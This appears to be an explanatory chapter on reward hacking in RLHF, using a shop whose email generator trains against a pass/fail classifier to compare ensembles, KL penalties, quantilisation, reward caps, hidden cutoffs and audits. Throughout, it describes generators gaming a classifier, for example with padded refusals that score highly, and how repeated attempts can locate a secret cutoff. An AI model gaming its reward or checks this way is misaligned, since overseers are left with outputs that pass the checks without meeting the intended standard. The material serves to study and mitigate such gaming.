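The attacks worked on three leading reward models. Human judges preferred the ordinary response to the adversary's higher-scoring one in 100% of cases for a Skywork model with 27 billion parameters, 83% for a Nemotron model with 70 billion and 79% for one with 340 billion. The Skywork model overrated responses that repeated the prompt, the smaller Nemotron model failed to detect gibberish in the middle of long texts, and the larger one rewarded missing punctuation. When language models replaced the human judges, DeepSeek-R1 confirmed 71% of the attacks on the smaller Nemotron model, but Llama 405B confirmed only 24%.

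The attack stopped working after two rounds of retraining. Generators trained against the repaired reward models kept improving on their starting point for two to three times as many steps as those trained against ordinary reward models. In a test scored by a gold reward model, their best quality was only slightly higher, so the main benefit was that they could be trained safely for longer.

The whole procedure took 672 GPU hours instead of 224. Adding more than about 1,000 adversarial examples made the results worse, perhaps because the examples were too similar. The method also depends on disagreement between two models, so it misses any bad response that both of them overrate.

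*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trains a reward model for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), using rejection sampling as the opponent. The reward model learns to give low scores to the responses that this sampling selects, while still fitting the human preference data. This pessimism may also lower the scores of good but unusual responses.

### Using several classifiers

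An *ensemble* combines the scores of several classifiers trained with different random seeds or on different parts of the data. The shop could use the average score, the lowest score, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement between the classifiers.

Requiring a draft to pass several classifiers helps less if they make the same mistakes. Suppose each of three classifiers passes 10% of refusals, and the shop sends a draft only if all three pass it. If their errors are independent, only 0.1% of refusals get through. If half of each classifier's errors come from a cue that leads all three to pass a refusal, about 5% get through. A generator optimised to pass the classifiers can then learn to use that cue every time.

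Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models resist over-optimisation better. But *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste and colleagues, 2023) points out that using a larger one isn't always feasible, because reward models are usually built from language models that already took extensive training. Bukharin and colleagues cite this study and one by Eisenstein and others as evidence that ensembles slow gaming but do not prevent it. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) cites the same two studies when noting that correlated errors can persist.

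Disagreement between models is also a poor predictor of quality for ordinary responses. Bukharin and colleagues found that two models' disagreement had a correlation of −0.05 with a gold reward model's score on ordinary responses, but −0.70 on the adversary's. Penalising disagreement may therefore catch adversarial responses but add noise to the scores of ordinary ones.

### What a new classifier does to old scores

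A score of 0.9 may mean something different after a reward model is retrained. Many reward models learn only from comparisons between two outputs, and Liu and colleagues explain in their statistical survey that such data determine only the differences between rewards. Adding the same constant to every reward fits the comparisons equally well. Two versions of a reward model can therefore rank every draft identically while a fixed cutoff passes 40% of drafts under one version and 60% under the other.

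Scores from a classifier trained on pass or fail labels are more constrained, but they can still shift. Suppose the shop adds so many refusals to the training data that the share of positives drops from 50% to 25%. If the drafts within each class otherwise look the same, every draft's log odds fall by ln 3, or about 1.1. A draft that used to score 0.95 now scores 0.86 and fails.

The shop then can't compare this month's pass rate with last month's. It can partly restore the comparison by scoring a fixed set of labelled drafts with both versions and running both on new mail for a while. The fixed set shows how the scale has moved, but it also needs new examples because it contains none of the tricks the generator learned later.

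### Penalties and early stopping

Optimising the generator less strongly against the classifier's score leaves the classifier's mistakes in place but gives the generator less opportunity to exploit them. Fu and colleagues trained the language model Gemma2-2B against a reward model. When they raised the weight of the KL penalty from 0.01 to 0.1, the reward was lower, but another language model, DeepSeek-V3, preferred the generator's responses more often.

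The penalty limits all movement away from the reference model, including movement towards better replies. If the reference model rarely answers refund requests well, a strong penalty keeps the generator from learning to answer them much better. Fu and colleagues, citing Kwa and colleagues, also note that the penalty can fail when the reward's errors are heavy-tailed, because a tiny change in the output distribution can then earn a huge reward.

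Early stopping has a similar effect to a penalty but requires a way to tell when to stop. The simplest is to have people regularly rate new outputs and to end training when the ratings fall. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, call this expensive and add that it works badly for a reward with several parts, because each part may stop being useful at a different point.

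Signals from inside the models take less effort to collect. Wang and colleagues describe one based on a loss of "energy", a measure of the size of the activations, in the generator's last layer, and another based on outliers in the reward model's internal representation of the outputs. These signals can warn of a problem early, but only human readers can confirm that quality has fallen.

### Quantilisation

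*Quantilisation* limits optimisation pressure with a guarantee. Jessica Taylor proposed it while at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). A quantiliser starts from a trusted distribution of actions, ranks them by score, and picks at random from the top fraction q instead of taking the best. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) illustrates the problem with a program that is told to make money on the stock market and doesn't account for whether it causes a crash.

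For the shop, the trusted distribution could be the reference model's drafts. With q = 10%, the shop would send a random draft from the top tenth for each email. Let D(a) be the probability that the reference model writes draft a, and Q(a) the probability that the quantiliser sends it. Ignoring ties, Q(a) equals D(a)/q for drafts in the top fraction and 0 for all others, so

Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q for every draft.

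Now let c(a) be any cost that is never negative, whether or not the score reflects it. Then

average cost under Q = Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ Σ D(a)c(a)/q = (average cost under D)/q.

Suppose one reference draft in 10,000 makes a promise that costs the shop £500. The average cost is 5p per draft, so a 10% quantiliser's average cost is at most 50p, even if the classifier scores such promises highly. The shop doesn't need to know in advance which drafts are dangerous for this limit to hold.

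Rejection sampling with unlimited attempts is a quantiliser for each email, with q equal to the share of drafts that pass. For the refund emails described earlier, 6% of drafts pass, so the cutoff can multiply the average harm by up to about 17. Best-of-n can multiply it by at most n, because a draft has only n chances to be drawn. A quantiliser with the same q for every email has an effective cutoff that varies between emails, so it may send drafts that score below 0.9.

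The bound is useful for rare harms but weak for common ones. In an earlier example, 2% of all drafts were padded refusals. A 10% quantiliser could send up to 20% padded refusals, and a 2% quantiliser could send only padded refusals. Repeating the procedure also weakens the bound. If the shop trains a new generator on the output of a 10% quantiliser and uses it as the next trusted distribution, the bound allows harm to increase by a factor of 100 after two rounds and 1,000 after three.

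*Embedded Agency* (2019) asks where trusted distributions come from. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) takes them from human demonstrations. It presents Taylor's result that quantilisation has the best guaranteed performance when the score may overrate actions by any amount but underrates them by at most a known amount. If the limits are the other way round, either full optimisation or copying the demonstrations gives the best guarantee. With no limit in either direction, only copying gives any guarantee.

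Carey tested the idea on three simulated tasks: driving a car out of a valley, hopping on one leg, and pinball. The quantilisers did better than full optimisation, which gamed the score on all three. But they clearly beat copying only on the hopping task, with q = 1%, and did somewhat worse than copying on the other two. Pinball was the only task where the guarantee applied. The pinball quantilisers learned from 380 recorded games, so the top tenth contained just 38, and a network trained on so few can only approximate the ideal quantiliser.

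### Capping the reward

Capping a score removes the incentive to raise it higher than necessary. Moskovitz and colleagues trained GPT-2 to continue everyday conversations using two scores, one for overlap with a human reply and one for matching its intent. They judged quality by other automatic measures. As either score rose, quality improved and then declined. They call the turning point a *proxy point*.

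They then trained generators to reach the proxy points without going past them. In one version, the training adjusted the weight on each score, lowering the weight when the average score was above its target and raising it when the average was below. They report better quality as a result. The best targets for the two scores together differed from those they found for each score alone, because the scores were correlated.

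Finding a proxy point requires a trusted measure of quality and, in the basic method, several training runs that continue past that point. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), which used the method as a baseline, repeated such runs and took the most conservative turning point. The shop's cutoff is not necessarily near the proxy point. If quality starts to fall when the average score is 0.8, capping the reward at 0.9 takes effect only after the decline has begun.

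Fu and colleagues capped the reward for each response and found that lowering the cap reduced gaming, much like a stronger KL penalty. They then proposed *Preference as Reward* (PAR), which subtracts the reward of a reference response from that of the new one and puts the difference through a sigmoid. The result rises quickly at first and levels off below 1. The table shows the length-adjusted rate at which DeepSeek-V3 preferred each generator to its starting model after one pass through the training data.

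| Remedy | Win rate |
|---|---|
| None | 0.1% |
| Separate scoring of length and quality (ODIN) | 0.0% |
| Penalty on the reward model's weights | 0.0% |
| Clipping to within one standard deviation of a running mean | 0.0% |
| Standardising by a running mean and deviation | 0.03% |
| Log of a sigmoid, centred on a high reference reward | 47.6% |
| Averaging the weights of several reward models (WARM) | 60.7% |
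| Rescaling between a running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
| PAR | 70.8% |

Five of the eight remedies left the generator worse than it started. ODIN is meant to stop a generator from gaining reward through length, but the generator trained with it wrote the longest responses, with an average length of 3,672 compared with 899 for the starting model. Clipping may have failed because its limits rise with the running mean, so the generator can keep increasing its reward.

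These results come from one small generator and a model judge, and they don't count a method's best performance if it peaked early. PAR's advantage was also smaller with GRPO, a training algorithm that has no *critic* (a network that predicts future rewards). Fu and colleagues conclude that much of PAR's benefit comes from keeping the critic stable. A high win rate can therefore reflect a more stable critic as well as resistance to gaming.

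Whether a cap at the cutoff helps the shop depends on which passes score higher. If padded refusals score 0.999 and genuine passes 0.95, as in the earlier log-odds reward example, a cap at 0.9 removes the strong preference for the refusals.

Capping the reward at the cutoff helps when the score no longer ranks outputs correctly above the cutoff, but does harm when it still ranks them well. Suppose that for refund emails the reference model writes one genuine pass for every five false ones, and that the genuine passes score 0.99 and the false ones 0.92. With β = 1 and an uncapped log-odds reward, the ideal generator favours genuine passes by a factor of 8.6, so 63% of its passes are genuine. With the cap, all passes get the same reward, and precision stays at the reference model's 17%.

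### Moving or hiding the cutoff

A higher cutoff helps only if it removes a larger share of false passes than of genuine ones, and honest applicants who score just above the old cutoff may then fail. The shop could instead draw the cutoff at random, say between 0.85 and 0.95. People would then have no single number to aim for, so they would no longer bunch at 0.9.

Random cutoffs do much less against training. Averaged over many drafts, they act as a capped reward that rises steadily between 0.85 and 0.95 and is flat above that, so a padded refusal that scores 0.999 always passes. The shop also has to draw the cutoff once per email, not once per attempt. A draft that scores 0.87 passes 20% of the time, but ten attempts with a new cutoff each time give it an 89% chance of passing at least once.

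Keeping the cutoff secret would stop someone who has only one try and doesn't know what to aim for. In Colombia, bunching appeared only after officials learned the scoring formula. But anyone who can see their own score and try repeatedly can halve the range of possible cutoffs with each attempt, so ten attempts narrow it to less than a thousandth of its original width. A generator trained to maximise the score doesn't need to know the cutoff.

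Randomising the cutoff or keeping it secret makes decisions less fair. With a random cutoff, one of two identical applications can pass while the other is rejected. If the cutoff is secret, a rejected applicant can't check the decision, though the operator can still disclose the rule to an independent auditor.

### Changing what happens after a pass

The shop can require a draft to pass several tests, such as whether it is positive, answers the request and follows the refund policy. Wang and colleagues recommend breaking a single score into separate aspects or explicit checklists, because a failure on one aspect may not show in a single number. If a padded refusal has log odds of 6 for "positive" and −1 for "answers the request", the average is 2.5, which is enough to clear a cutoff of 0.9, but with separate cutoffs the refusal fails on "answers the request".

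Tests with different criteria are more useful than copies of the same classifier because they are less likely to make the same errors. Bukharin and colleagues found that attacks on one Nemotron reward model did not carry over to the other. But requiring drafts to pass more tests also means rejecting more good ones. If each of five independent tests accepts 95% of good drafts, only 77% pass all five.

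Human review of a random sample of passes is mainly useful for measuring and deterring gaming, because reading 5% of passes before they are sent stops at most 5% of the false ones. The sample has to be random, since reviewing only borderline scores would miss the padded refusals that score highest.

The shop can also feed the reviews back into training. If a pass earns 1 and a fail earns 0, replacing the 1 with a penalty of 19 for each false pass found in a 5% review brings the average reward for false passes down to 0. If the readers catch only half of the false passes they see, the penalty must be 39. These rare, large penalties make the reward noisy, and Fu and colleagues warn that large rewards make it harder for the critic to learn.

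Where a false pass does serious harm, the shop should accept drafts automatically only if an audit supports the precision it needs. If a false pass does 99 times as much harm as a genuine pass does good, precision has to exceed 99%. An audit of 300 passes that finds no false ones can support about that level. If a false pass does 999 times as much harm, the audit has to cover about 3,000 passes without finding a false one, and the shop has to repeat it after each round of training. It may then be less work for a person to read every draft.

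### Keeping the rule or changing it

Keeping the classifier and cutoff fixed lets the operator compare pass rates over time and lets an auditor reproduce old decisions. It also means that two people who submit the same text in different months get the same result. A fixed target also makes the generator easier to train. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* notes that training against a changing series of reward models complicates convergence.

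But a fixed cutoff does not keep the standard fixed if the generator changes. In the shop's first example, neither the classifier nor the cutoff changed, yet precision fell from 95% to 9.7%. Identical texts still got the same result, but honest writers fared worse than those who had learned the cues. When a generator trains against the score, this is a strong reason to change the classifier whenever an audit shows that precision has fallen.

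The operator can keep many of the advantages of a fixed rule by releasing changes as numbered versions on announced dates and storing each old version with its cutoff. It hardly matters if a draft customer email that passed in March fails in April, but this kind of change matters a great deal for an examination or a welfare benefit. In those cases, the operator should change the rule between rounds of applications and judge everyone in the same round by the same version.
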